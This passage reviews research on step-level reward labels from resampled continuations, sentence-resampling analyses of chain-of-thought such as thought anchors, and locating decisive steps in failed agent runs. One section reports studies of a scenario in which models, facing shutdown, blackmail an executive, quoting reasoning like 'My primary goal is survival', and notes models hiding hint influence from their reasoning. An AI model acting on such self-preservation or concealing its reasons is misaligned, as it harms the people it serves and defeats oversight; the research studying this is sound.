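Later work changed parts of the basic scheme, but researchers' views of what the labels meant changed more. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) starts the binary search at a point that depends on the problem's difficulty, after finding in 22,000 failed solutions that difficulty strongly predicts where the first error falls. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) applies the search to about 553,000 failed solutions to problems with images. *StepWiser*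 (2025) uses labels based on final answers to train a grader that writes out its reasoning before judging a step.

### Value, correctness and change in value

A process label could describe any of three quantities.

- The *value of the prefix* is the chance that the policy succeeds from just after the step. The soft label estimates this.
- The *correctness of the step* is whether it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. It doesn't depend on who continues.
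- The *change in value* is the value after the step minus the value before it. In written reasoning, this equals the step's advantage.

Suppose a model is calculating the cost of 17 tickets at 12 dollars each and writes 194 instead of 204. It usually checks its arithmetic before answering, so most continuations correct the error, and the value falls only from 0.80 to 0.70. The incorrect step will therefore almost certainly get a hard label of 1.

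Suppose the model solves a geometry problem 40% of the time, usually with coordinates. In one solution, it correctly reduces the problem to a trigonometric equation that it rarely solves. The step is correct, but the value falls to 0.05, and the hard label will be 0 about two times in three. A stronger model might solve the equation easily, and the same step would then get a high label.

| Step | Correct? | Value before | Value after | Change | Chance of a good hard label (N = 8) |
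|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip that the model usually repairs | No | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | nearly 100% |
| Correct equation that the model can't solve | Yes | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 34% |
| Restating a problem that the model rarely solves | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 34% |
| Misreading the question | No | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.58 | 15% |

The unsolvable equation and the restatement lead to the same value, so they are equally likely to be labelled good. But the equation removed most of this model's chance of success, while the restatement left it unchanged. We can separate them by subtracting the preceding step's soft label from each step's own, which requires no extra continuations. The difference is noisier than either label, though. With eight continuations at each point and success rates near one half, its standard error is about 0.25.

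*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both kinds of mistake by a grader trained on hard labels. The grader gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. It gave only 40.3 to a step that correctly converts 212 from base 3 to 23. These scores reflect the trained grader's own errors as well as those in its labels.

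### Measuring the quality of the labels

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared step labels from continuations, a language-model judge and people. The team labelled each step of about 860,000 solutions twice, once using eight continuations and once using the judgement of a 72-billion-parameter model. They trained one grader on each set of labels and a third on the human labels of PRM800K.

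They then ran two tests, ProcessBench and Best-of-8. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy in locating the error in faulty solutions and the accuracy in accepting correct ones. In Best-of-8, the grader picks one of eight solutions, and the score is the share of picks with the right final answer, averaged over seven sets of problems.

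| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1, all problems | F1, grade-school problems | F1, olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9 |

Labels from continuations gave the best results of the three on grade-school problems and by far the worst on olympiad-level ones. On the hardest problems, the grader trained on them accepted only 54% of the correct solutions, while the grader trained on the judge's labels accepted 95%. This fits the case of the unsolvable equation, because on a hard problem even continuations from a correct prefix often fail to reach the right answer. Continuations and the judge labelled the same solutions, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing either with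 PRM800K, which has different solutions as well as different labels.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that continuations measure a step's value, whereas a grader of steps should measure correctness. They therefore kept a solution only if the judge's labels and the labels from continuations placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and a grader trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter grader trained on a larger version of the filtered dataset, with 1.5 million examples, reached an F1 of 73.5. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) later reached 69.5 using about 400,000 examples with a mixture of human and automatic labels.

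The filtering also affects the choice between soft and hard labels. In a small test by Luo and colleagues, graders trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. They also tried requiring more than one success in eight before calling a step correct, and each stricter threshold made the grader worse. This makes sense if the aim is to detect correctness, because a correct step on a hard problem may have a value of only 0.10, and a stricter rule would reject it more often. But one success in eight is a poor indication that the model will probably succeed from that step.

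*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied where the labels go wrong. It used four small models as completers on the ProcessBench solutions, with eight continuations per step, and compared the first step with no successful continuation with the first error that people had marked. When the labels put the error too early, the completer usually had a low success rate on the problem. For a strong mathematical model, labels that put the error too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved, where it could repair a mistake and carry on.

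Their method, also called SCAN, therefore labels only failed solutions to problems that the completer usually solves. For the steps just before the apparent error, it replaces the hard label with

min(soft label / success rate from the start of the problem, 1).

The adjusted label is the fraction of the model's original chance of success that remains after the step. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time and the soft label is 0.6, the adjusted label is 1, because the solution so far has not reduced the model's chance of success. The adjustment brings the label closer to measuring a change in value, though the change is measured from the start of the problem rather than from the previous step. Together, these changes raised F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1, with a completer of only 1.5 billion parameters.

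Xie and colleagues checked the labels directly, without training a grader, by comparing hard labels with human ones on the test portion of PRM800K. They used seven completers of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The labels matched the human ones 61% to 67% of the time, much less than the 86% on Math-Shepherd's grade-school steps, and the largest completer did no better than the smallest. A larger completer gets stuck less often but also repairs more mistakes, so it does not reliably improve the labels.

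To correct for continuations that repair the step under study, they have a second language model read each successful continuation and check whether it explicitly corrects that step. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure. For example, if six of eight continuations succeed but all six first fix the step, the soft label drops from 0.75 to 0 and the hard label from 1 to 0. This raised the labels' agreement with people to 67–71%, depending on the completer and the judge, so about three labels in ten were still wrong.

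To correct the remaining label errors, Xie and colleagues trained a grader on the corrected labels and used it to score every step in the training data. Where the score differed from the label by more than a threshold, they replaced the label with the score, then trained again. They did this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 with the raw labels, 44.3 with the corrected ones and 57.4 after the repeated training. Replacing labels this way is risky because a confidently wrong grader will overwrite good labels, but F1 improved in every round.

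The correction is right for judging correctness but would be a mistake for measuring a step effect, which includes the agent's own repairs.

### Value labels in search

Search provides the best case for labels that measure value. A program that is extending several partial solutions has to pick the ones the model is likely to finish correctly. It should prefer the solution with the arithmetic slip, labelled 0.70, to the one with the correct but unsolvable equation, labelled 0.05, although a perfect judge of correctness would choose the second. On this view, the labels do their job well and should not be tested as error detectors.

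The Qwen comparison gives this reply some support. The three graders ranked in the opposite order on Best-of-8 from ProcessBench, with continuations first and human labels last. But only one percentage point separated first from last, and all three scored below the 66.2% achieved by a simple majority vote. Best-of-8 is also an indirect test of search, because the grader chooses among finished solutions.

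Part of the reversal arises because Best-of-8 scores only the final answer. When Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with correct final answers by hand, they found reasoning errors in many of them, especially on harder problems. Overlooking such errors doesn't lower a grader's Best-of-8 score, while catching them may lead it to reject a solution that would have counted as right. This favours value labels for somebody who needs only the answer, but not for somebody who will read the proof or reuse the method.

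People who use value labels also have to combine them differently. People often score a whole solution by multiplying its step scores, which is reasonable if each score is the probability that one step is correct. But each value already includes the prospects of all the later steps, so multiplying values counts those prospects more than once. If one solution has values of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 after its three steps and another has 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, multiplying favours the second, by 0.29 to 0.25, although the first has reached the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score alone worked better for graders trained on continuations, while multiplying or taking the minimum worked better for graders trained on other labels.

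A step's value also depends on the completer used to estimate it. Before Wang and colleagues improved a model by reinforcement learning, their grader chose correct MATH solutions more often than a majority vote did. Afterwards, the grader was correct 41.1% of the time and the vote 42.3%. The researchers suggest that the grader was no longer good enough for the stronger model.

Search also makes noise in the labels more harmful, because a program that always extends the highest-scoring prefix tends to choose prefixes whose scores are too high. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) shows that this can lead a search into a dead end even when good prefixes are available. The paper instead keeps any prefix that would remain competitive if the scores were somewhat wrong, which improved guided search by 17% to 35% on average.

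Better error detection can also improve selection. When Xie and colleagues corrected their labels, Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7%, and the repeated training raised it to 75.9%, about level with a majority vote at 75.8%. Value is the right target for search in principle, but raw labels from eight continuations estimate it noisily, and work on correctness has so far helped both error detection and selection.

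### Labels for agents' actions

*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) applies the method, earlier used in mathematics, to agents that shop on a simulated website (WebShop), query databases and do household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld). Its training method, IPR, first trains a small model to imitate successful runs by GPT-4. At each step of those runs, the trained agent then proposes its own action. A frozen copy of the agent continues five times from GPT-4's action and five times from the agent's. If the continuations from the agent's action score lower by more than a threshold, and the agent's own run also ends with a lower reward, the two become a training pair that teaches the agent to prefer GPT-4's choice.

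This estimates a step effect, which Math-Shepherd's labels do not. GPT-4's action is the original step, and the agent's own choice is the alternative. The agent improves over several rounds of training while the frozen copy does not, so the later estimates describe what an older, weaker agent would have achieved.

IPR achieved an average reward of 69.4, compared with 60.6 for imitation alone and 66.4 for an earlier method that compares only whole runs. When Xiong and colleagues removed the step-level comparisons from training, the score on WebShop fell from 71.3 to 66.4. IPR took three times as long to train as the earlier method.

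The researchers also checked the estimates against a hand-written rule that scores each page of the shopping site. The test used only pairs of actions whose estimated values differed by more than 0.35, and the rule and the estimates agreed on the better action in up to 82% of them. Training on WebShop used a threshold of 0.01, which admits many closer pairs, and the estimates probably order those less reliably.

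In ALFWorld, where runs either pass or fail, the threshold was 0.5. With five continuations in each arm, an action exceeds it only if its continuations succeed at least three fewer times than the other action's. If both actions led to success half the time, this would happen by chance in 5.5% of comparisons, which is a reasonable error rate for training data.

*ATLAS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on only the critical steps of expert runs, up to 30% of the total, and normally uses GPT-4o to choose them. Agents trained this way scored 65.9 on average on familiar tasks, compared with 60.5 for training on every step and 59.9 for training on a random 30%. In a side experiment, the researchers instead chose the steps by running five continuations from each step of the expert's run. They used a much lower threshold, calling a step critical if the estimated value changed by more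 than 0.1 from one step to the next.

With five pass/fail continuations, the possible estimates are 0.2 apart, so the threshold of 0.1 excludes only steps where the two counts are identical. If a step has no effect and the true value is 0.5 before and after it, the standard error of the difference is 0.32, three times the threshold. The counts would then differ 75% of the time, and the step would appear to raise the value 38% of the time. By the earlier power calculation, reliably detecting a real change of 0.1 in this range takes about 390 continuations at each point.

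In practice, the rule selected few steps. Chen and colleagues report that the estimates were often inaccurate, with values of 0 early in a run and 1 later. Chance differences are rare when the true value is close to 0 or 1, so the worst case of 75% does not describe their data as a whole. But a true value of 0.1 would produce no successes in five continuations 59% of the time, so five continuations can't reliably distinguish it from 0. A gradual improvement over many steps can therefore look like one sudden jump.

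Agents trained on these steps scored 78.6 in BabyAI, a grid-world game, and agents trained on GPT-4o's choices scored 78.9. Both scored 60.0 on weather queries. This is weak evidence that the two methods find the same steps, because the weather test has only 20 questions and the researchers did not report how much the two selections overlapped.

In another experiment, they restarted an untrained agent just after each critical step GPT-4o had chosen. Its score rose from 54.8 to 76.4 in BabyAI and from 18 to 44 in a maze. However, restarting from any later point in an expert's run leaves the agent less to do. A comparison with restarts after non-critical steps at similar positions would have shown how much of the gain came from the critical steps.

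Chen and colleagues could not use continuations in some of their environments, because resetting them generated a new goal at random. Long runs also required too many model calls. They calculate that 2,000 runs of 25 steps would need at least 650,000 calls with one continuation per step. Five continuations per step would therefore take more than three million calls, and 390 would take about 250 million.

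## Resampling sentences in written reasoning

Researchers also resample continuations to find out which parts of a model's written reasoning lead to its answer. People read this reasoning to learn why a model made a decision, or to catch it planning something harmful, but the text alone doesn't reliably show which parts affected the answer. In an example from Macar and colleagues, a model screening job applicants rejected the candidate 99% of the time when its reasoning included "Therefore, the answer is no". Yet adding that sentence had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

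Copying the text restores the state, so the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as removing a sentence and how to score the change.

### Removing a sentence and comparing the answers

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from the MATH dataset and picked ten hard problems with middling success rates. For each of the ten, they kept the full text of the model's reasoning from one correct and one incorrect run, for a total of 20 traces. They then measured each sentence in four steps.

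1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation starts with a replacement sentence.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and let the model continue another 100 times.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations whose replacement differs in meaning from the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The researchers call the result *resampling importance* when they skip the third step and compare with a plain redraw, and *counterfactual importance* when they include that step, which makes the comparison an exclusion contrast. Their cut-off for a different meaning was a similarity of 0.8, the median in their data. They left out the late part of each trace, where more than 98% of continuations already gave the same answer.

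A mathematics problem can have many wrong answers, so the fourth step compares whole distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let P(a) be the share of continuations that end in answer a when a different sentence replaces the original, and Q(a) the share when the original stays. The divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the model answers 19 and 20 equally often without the sentence, and with it answers 19 in 80% of continuations and 20 in the other 20%. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. The table shows this score for other cases.

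| Answers without the sentence | Answers with the sentence | Change in accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% right, 50% wrong | 80% right, 20% wrong | +30 points | 0.22 |
| 50% right, 50% wrong | 20% right, 80% wrong | −30 points | 0.22 |
| 50% right, 50% wrong | 59% right, 41% wrong | +9 points | 0.016 |
| 90% right, 10% wrong | 99% right, 1% wrong | +9 points | 0.14 |
| 50% right, 40% wrong answer A, 10% wrong answer B | 50% right, 10% wrong answer A, 40% wrong answer B | 0 | 0.42 |

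A helpful sentence and a harmful one can get the same KL score, and the highest score in the table belongs to a sentence that leaves accuracy unchanged. Du, Hoyle and colleagues object to KL scores for both reasons in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) and use the advantage instead. Not knowing whether a sentence helped or hurt matters little if you only want to know which sentences shaped the reasoning. The sensitivity to shifts from one wrong answer to another is more serious, because a hard problem can have a dozen wrong answers.

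KL scores from small samples are also too high on average. Two samples from the same distribution always differ a little, and the divergence cannot be negative, so the errors don't cancel. If a sentence has no effect and there are k reasonably common answers, the average score is about

(k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m),

where n and m are the numbers of continuations in the two sets. With 100 in each set and two common answers, this is 0.01. If only ten replacements pass the meaning filter and there are five common answers, it is about 0.2, as much as the real 30-point effect in the table. The formula also breaks down if an answer appears in the first set but never in the second, since it then divides by zero. Researchers have to add a small amount to the counts to avoid this, and the amount they choose affects the scores.

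### Plans, calculations and early answers

Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight types. About a third were calculations, a fifth recalled facts, 15.5% stated plans, and 14.0% expressed doubt or backtracked. Plans and doubts had larger effects than calculations when the model finished its reasoning, but calculations had the largest effects when it had to answer immediately. The researchers called the most influential sentences "thought anchors".

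To get the immediate answers, the researchers added the opening words of a final answer after each sentence and sampled 100 completions. Earlier work had often relied on this test alone.

One of their traces shows why the two tests disagree. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. This is one too many, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, continuations succeed less and less often. In sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, and the success rate jumps. It reaches the decimal value, 419,430, and the correct count, 19, only later. The test that asks for an immediate answer therefore misses the turning point, because after sentence 13 the model has only a plan.

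Suppose a model writes a plan and then a calculation. When forced to answer immediately, it is right 10% of the time before the plan, 10% after the plan and 90% after the calculation. When allowed to continue reasoning from the same points, it is right 40%, 90% and 90% of the time. The whole improvement is attributed to the calculation under the first method and to the plan under the second. The results differ because forced answers show what the model can already conclude from its text, while full continuations show which step made the outcome likely.

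The meaning filter may also lower the ranking of calculations. Sentence vectors tend to capture topic and wording better than exact numbers, so "6 × 16 = 96" and "6 × 16 = 86" would probably count as having the same meaning. The filter would then discard arithmetic slips, the replacements that would best show how much a calculation matters. Bogdan and colleagues did find fewer replacements with a different meaning for calculations than for plans and doubts, and they warn that scores based on fewer than ten such replacements vary a lot. Small samples also bias scores upward, but that should make calculations look more important, so it can't explain why they ranked low.

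The threshold of 0.8 is arbitrary. Because it is the median similarity, it labels half of all replacements as different, however similar they are. A lower threshold would keep only the replacements least similar to the original, and a higher one would include paraphrases. Repeating the analysis at several thresholds would show whether the ranking depends on which one is used.

### Do the findings replicate?

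Bogdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and again found that plans and doubts mattered more than calculations. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one model. But the second experiment used the same ten problems, and both models were trained to reason using outputs from DeepSeek's R1, so both may reproduce its reasoning patterns.

Du and colleagues ran a larger test without a meaning filter. They took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and sampled ten solutions to each from three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with long "thinking" mode switched off. They also ran the smallest model with thinking on, using three of the benchmarks. They sampled 50 continuations from every step and estimated how much the step changed the chance of reaching the solution's own final answer, right or wrong. They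 called a step *consequential* if it changed that chance by more than 10 percentage points.

Such steps were rare, making up about 2% of the total in the smallest model without thinking. In correct solutions, expressions of doubt and self-checks were most often consequential. With thinking on, the leading type was expressions of doubt on two sets of competition problems and calculations on grade-school problems.

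Both teams therefore found that doubt and backtracking matter. We can be less sure of the low rank of calculations, or of self-checks, which had fairly low importance in *Thought Anchors*. We can't trace the disagreement to one cause, because Du and colleagues used a much smaller model, a different score and a plain redraw as the alternative.

It is hard to predict a single sentence's effect from its type. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which had no effect. Later it wrote "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The second sentence raised the chance of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to a wrong sign.

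Du and colleagues also tested whether the estimated effects of individual steps replicate. They split the 50 continuations at each step into two random halves, looked for effects in one half and tested them again in the other. When they compared each step only with its neighbour, only 10% to 36% of the apparent effects replicated. The rate rose to 97% to 99% when they assumed that the value stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps, which let them pool the continuations from every step in a stretch. A stretch of 25 steps supplies 1,250 continuations instead of 50.

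The assumption fails when the value climbs gradually. In simulations where the value rose steadily over ten steps, the method wrongly credited a single step 67% of the time. Between 2% and 13% of the real solutions showed signs of such a climb, with the highest share in thinking mode. In *Thought Anchors*, which used 100 continuations per sentence, the average score for a type of sentence is therefore more trustworthy than the score of any one sentence.

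*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses the idea of thought anchors without resampling, to save compute. It picks out sentences that receive concentrated attention from later parts of the trace, and also finds that many are plans or reflections. This is weak support for the original finding, because in Bogdan and colleagues' data the attention a sentence received had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with its measured effect on later sentences.

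*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) masks combinations of earlier passages and measures the effect on the text the model actually wrote. It rightly says that resampling takes a lot of compute, but wrongly says that it doesn't link one sentence to another. Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to link sentences by comparing how often a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appeared with and without the earlier one. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, the calculation "So, the difference is 187 − 98 = 89" raised the chance of a later remark that this seemed a large difference by 24 percentage points, so a calculation can matter by prompting the model to check its work.

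### Ideas that come back

When a sentence is cut from a model's reasoning, the model may express the same idea a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues measure how hard an idea is to remove. They resample from the sentence and search the new text for the closest match to the original. If the match is similar enough, they resample again from that point. An idea's *resilience* is the number of rounds before it stops reappearing.

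A second score, *counterfactual++ importance*, is the same KL divergence, but the set without the sentence contains only traces in which nothing similar appears later.

This condition can create an effect where none exists. Suppose a model sends a threat half the time, whether or not its reasoning includes a particular sentence about survival, and that it writes something similar later in 80% of the traces that end in a threat and 20% of the others. Among traces where the idea never returns, only 20% end in a threat, because the condition discards most of the traces that contain one. Compared with the 50% rate when the sentence stays, this looks like a 30-point effect, with a KL divergence of 0.19. The filter in *Thought Anchors* avoids this problem because it depends only on the replacement sentence, so it changes the alternative without selecting on what follows.

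A safer method is to resample from each point where the idea reappears, keeping the text before it, and to discard no traces. This estimates what the model does when it can't express the idea. The resilience procedure is similar but limits the number of rounds. Dropping traces in which the idea still appears after the last round would remove the cases where it was most persistent. The share of traces dropped would show how serious this selection is.

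### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario that Lynch and colleagues devised in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a company. Alex learns from the emails that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will erase it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models blackmail Kyle, and their reasoning often includes remarks such as "My primary goal is survival."

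The researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open models and ran 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the endings into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. In all four models, remarks about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail happened about half the time, that would be a change of two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan scored higher. With the ordinary counterfactual score, all sentence types had looked about equally important.

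Plans score high partly by definition. A model can hardly write a blackmail email without planning to, so traces that never mention such a plan will rarely end in blackmail. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, but it is puzzlingly small. With two common outcomes and 100 continuations in each set, chance alone would produce an average of 0.01. Scores well below that suggest that nearly all the continuations ended the same way, or that the calculation pooled or smoothed the counts. If nearly all ended in blackmail, most sentences could do little to change the outcome.

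A separate test supports the result. When the researchers inserted self-preservation remarks into traces, the blackmail rate hardly changed, whether the remarks were handwritten or came from the model itself. The remarks therefore seem to have little effect on blackmail in this scenario.

That does not show that the model has no motive to preserve itself, and Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding, not proof that self-preservation plays no part. The emails still contain the threat of deletion after the remark is removed, and the model may respond to that threat without mentioning it. Changing the emails so that nobody plans to erase Alex would test the motive more directly. Any edit to a model's sentences can also show less if the model can reason without writing it down. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model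 lifecycle?* that this ability grows as models get better at predicting text.

### Handwritten and model-generated insertions

Macar and colleagues used the same scenario, and one in which the model might expose private information as a whistleblower, to compare ways of steering a model by inserting sentences into its reasoning. The sentences expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, considered consequences, suggested an alternative, called for a pause or questioned the plan. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

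Sentences from the first three sources barely changed how often the model resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing, while on-policy sentences expressing certain meanings eliminated the behaviour. The researchers had chosen the five most influential positions in each trace, but randomly chosen positions gave a similar pattern.

They also classified the text just after each insertion by whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan. They repeated this with mathematics problems.

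| Task | Ignored: handwritten | Ignored: on-policy | Changed plan: handwritten | Changed plan: on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as on-policy ones but had little effect on the outcome, presumably because the model returned to its earlier course. In mathematics, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan more often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The advantage of on-policy sentences may therefore apply mainly to decisions like the one in the blackmail scenario.

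The comparison also doesn't separate a sentence's origin from its content. A typical handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which would fit almost anywhere, whereas a sentence sampled on the spot can address the idea the model has just raised. The researchers tried to address this by having an AI agent write insertions with access to the probability the model assigned to them. These were still less effective than on-policy sentences, so high probability alone doesn't make an insertion as effective. Handwritten sentences that named the specific flaw in the current plan would be a fairer test.

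### Moving hinted reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Models can be influenced by information that their reasoning never mentions. If a prompt says that a professor thinks the answer is B, a model will choose B more often and may justify it without mentioning the professor. Because the reasoning then contains no sentence about the hint to remove, Macar and colleagues instead moved the reasoning into a prompt without the hint.

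The researchers asked R1-Distill-Qwen-14B each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without. For each of 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least ten percentage points, they chose one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of each trace into a prompt with no hint, sampled 100 continuations, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

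The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The model didn't immediately reject the copied reasoning, which suggests that it contained no glaring error. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices. The alternative is that the model settles on the answer first and then makes up an argument for it.

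The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because any trace that ends in answer B will push a model towards B as we copy more of it, whether or not a hint was involved. Transplanting unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the rise is specific to the hint. The wording across all the traces is a better clue. The word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint, so a hinted model apparently questions itself less.

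Du and colleagues left a hint in the prompt and got a different result. They gave the smallest Qwen3 model, with thinking on, 100 stories in which most readers had judged the author to be in the wrong, and asked for its verdict on each. Without the hint, 58% of responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt said that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, 15% did, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time.

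The two results are compatible. When the hint is in the prompt, the answer is nearly certain from the start, so no sentence can change it much. Once the hint is removed, it can influence the answer only through the copied sentences, so their effect becomes visible. Low scores for every sentence in a trace can therefore mean that something in the prompt had already determined the answer.

Macar and colleagues used a design that takes less compute to study hiring decisions by Qwen3-8B. For each of eight résumés, they varied only the candidate's name, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They sampled 500 traces for every version and ran one continuation from each sentence. One continuation gives almost no information about a single sentence's effect, so they grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions within each group. For one résumé, sentences noting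 that the candidate was bilingual lowered the rate by 5.9 percentage points, and sentences recalling that the question was only whether to interview raised it by 6.2 points.

Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to favour an interview, though the correlation was only 0.25. In a separate regression, the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between the two groups. The regression didn't use resampling, so it could attribute part of the gap to sentences that accompany a decision without causing it, like the "Therefore, the answer is no" that the same researchers warn about.

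The hints and résumés, like the mathematics problems, were selected in a way that favoured cases where the answer can go either way, because the hints had to work and the résumés had to produce mixed decisions. Du and colleagues found that fewer responses contained consequential steps on the easier benchmarks, so a random sample of everyday questions would probably contain fewer thought anchors.

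### Following the whole distribution of answers

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tracked how the distribution of answers changes over a whole trace, without comparing each sentence with a replacement. They tested sixteen open models on four sets of mathematics and science questions.

Two traces can end with the same answer even if the chance of that answer stays at 90% throughout one and rises from 10% to 40% to 90% in the other. Uncertainty alone doesn't distinguish such cases, because a model that is 90% sure of the right answer can have the same entropy as one that is 90% sure of a wrong answer.

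The researchers classify failed runs by what happened to the correct answer. In some runs, it was never the most likely answer. In others, it was the most likely at the start but lost its lead, and in others it took the lead partway and then lost it. In the rest, it was still the most likely answer at the end, but the model sampled a different one. Models with similar accuracy had different mixtures of these failures, and of the corresponding kinds of success. For every property the researchers measured, individual traces from one model on one dataset varied more than the averages for different models or datasets did.

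With 16 continuations per point, some of this variety is noise. If two answers are equally likely throughout a trace, the apparent leader will change (or become tied) between neighbouring points 64% of the time. Even if the correct answer stays at 70% probability against a single wrong answer, there is a 30% chance that the wrong answer will appear to lead at one or more of 14 intermediate points. A stable success would then look like one in which the model went wrong and recovered. Running a second set of continuations on some traces would show how often the classification changes.

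Their claim that different goals favour different patterns of reasoning is also doubtful. In the most accurate quarter of model and dataset pairs, models considered fewer answers at once, changed their leading answer less often and committed to it earlier. The quarter with the shortest reasoning showed the opposite pattern, which the researchers link to efficiency. But that quarter averaged 56 tokens of reasoning and only 18.6% accuracy, compared with 240 tokens and 78.8% in the most accurate quarter, so its pattern looks more like guessing.

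Du and colleagues drew a similar curve for each of their solutions to see how thinking mode changes it. Thinking mode raised the share of solutions in which success was more likely than not at every step from 24% to 61%. They conclude that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". This doesn't follow, because each continuation from the first step includes all the reasoning the model writes after it. A high success rate at that point shows that the model will probably find the answer. Testing whether it already has the answer would require making it respond immediately, as in the forced-answer test.

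## Finding the step that decided a failed run

When an agent fails a task, its developers want to know which step to fix. They often give the transcript to a language model and ask it to name the *decisive step*, which benchmarks define as the earliest step where correcting the agent's action would have made the run succeed. One could test this by correcting the action and continuing the run from there, but a model that only reads the transcript has to guess the result.

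*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentLocate, in which a judge model names a step, several other models reread the transcript and vote, and the researchers fine-tune the judge on the results. They acknowledge that the judge never executes a correction. The voters see the same transcript as the judge, along with its answer, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. Xia and colleagues object to replay because changing one step also changes later prompts and tool results, which can make the conclusions unstable. This is a good objection to rerunning a step once, but averaging over many continuations largely answers it.

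Few researchers have restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent from there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that had done this, and the other found three.

### What the labels record

According to Shah, early methods identified the right step at most about 14% of the time on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 labelled failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that the best later systems reached 52% on one part of the benchmark and 28% on the other. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* attributes much of the poor performance to the benchmarks, which assume a single root cause when several answers may be reasonable.

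Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failures by customer-service agents to see how often a decisive step exists. For each task, they worked out the correct final state of the database, then looked for the agent's first change that made that state unreachable. Only 66 failures (11.1%) had such a step. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the task, and by convention the label goes to the point where it gave up.

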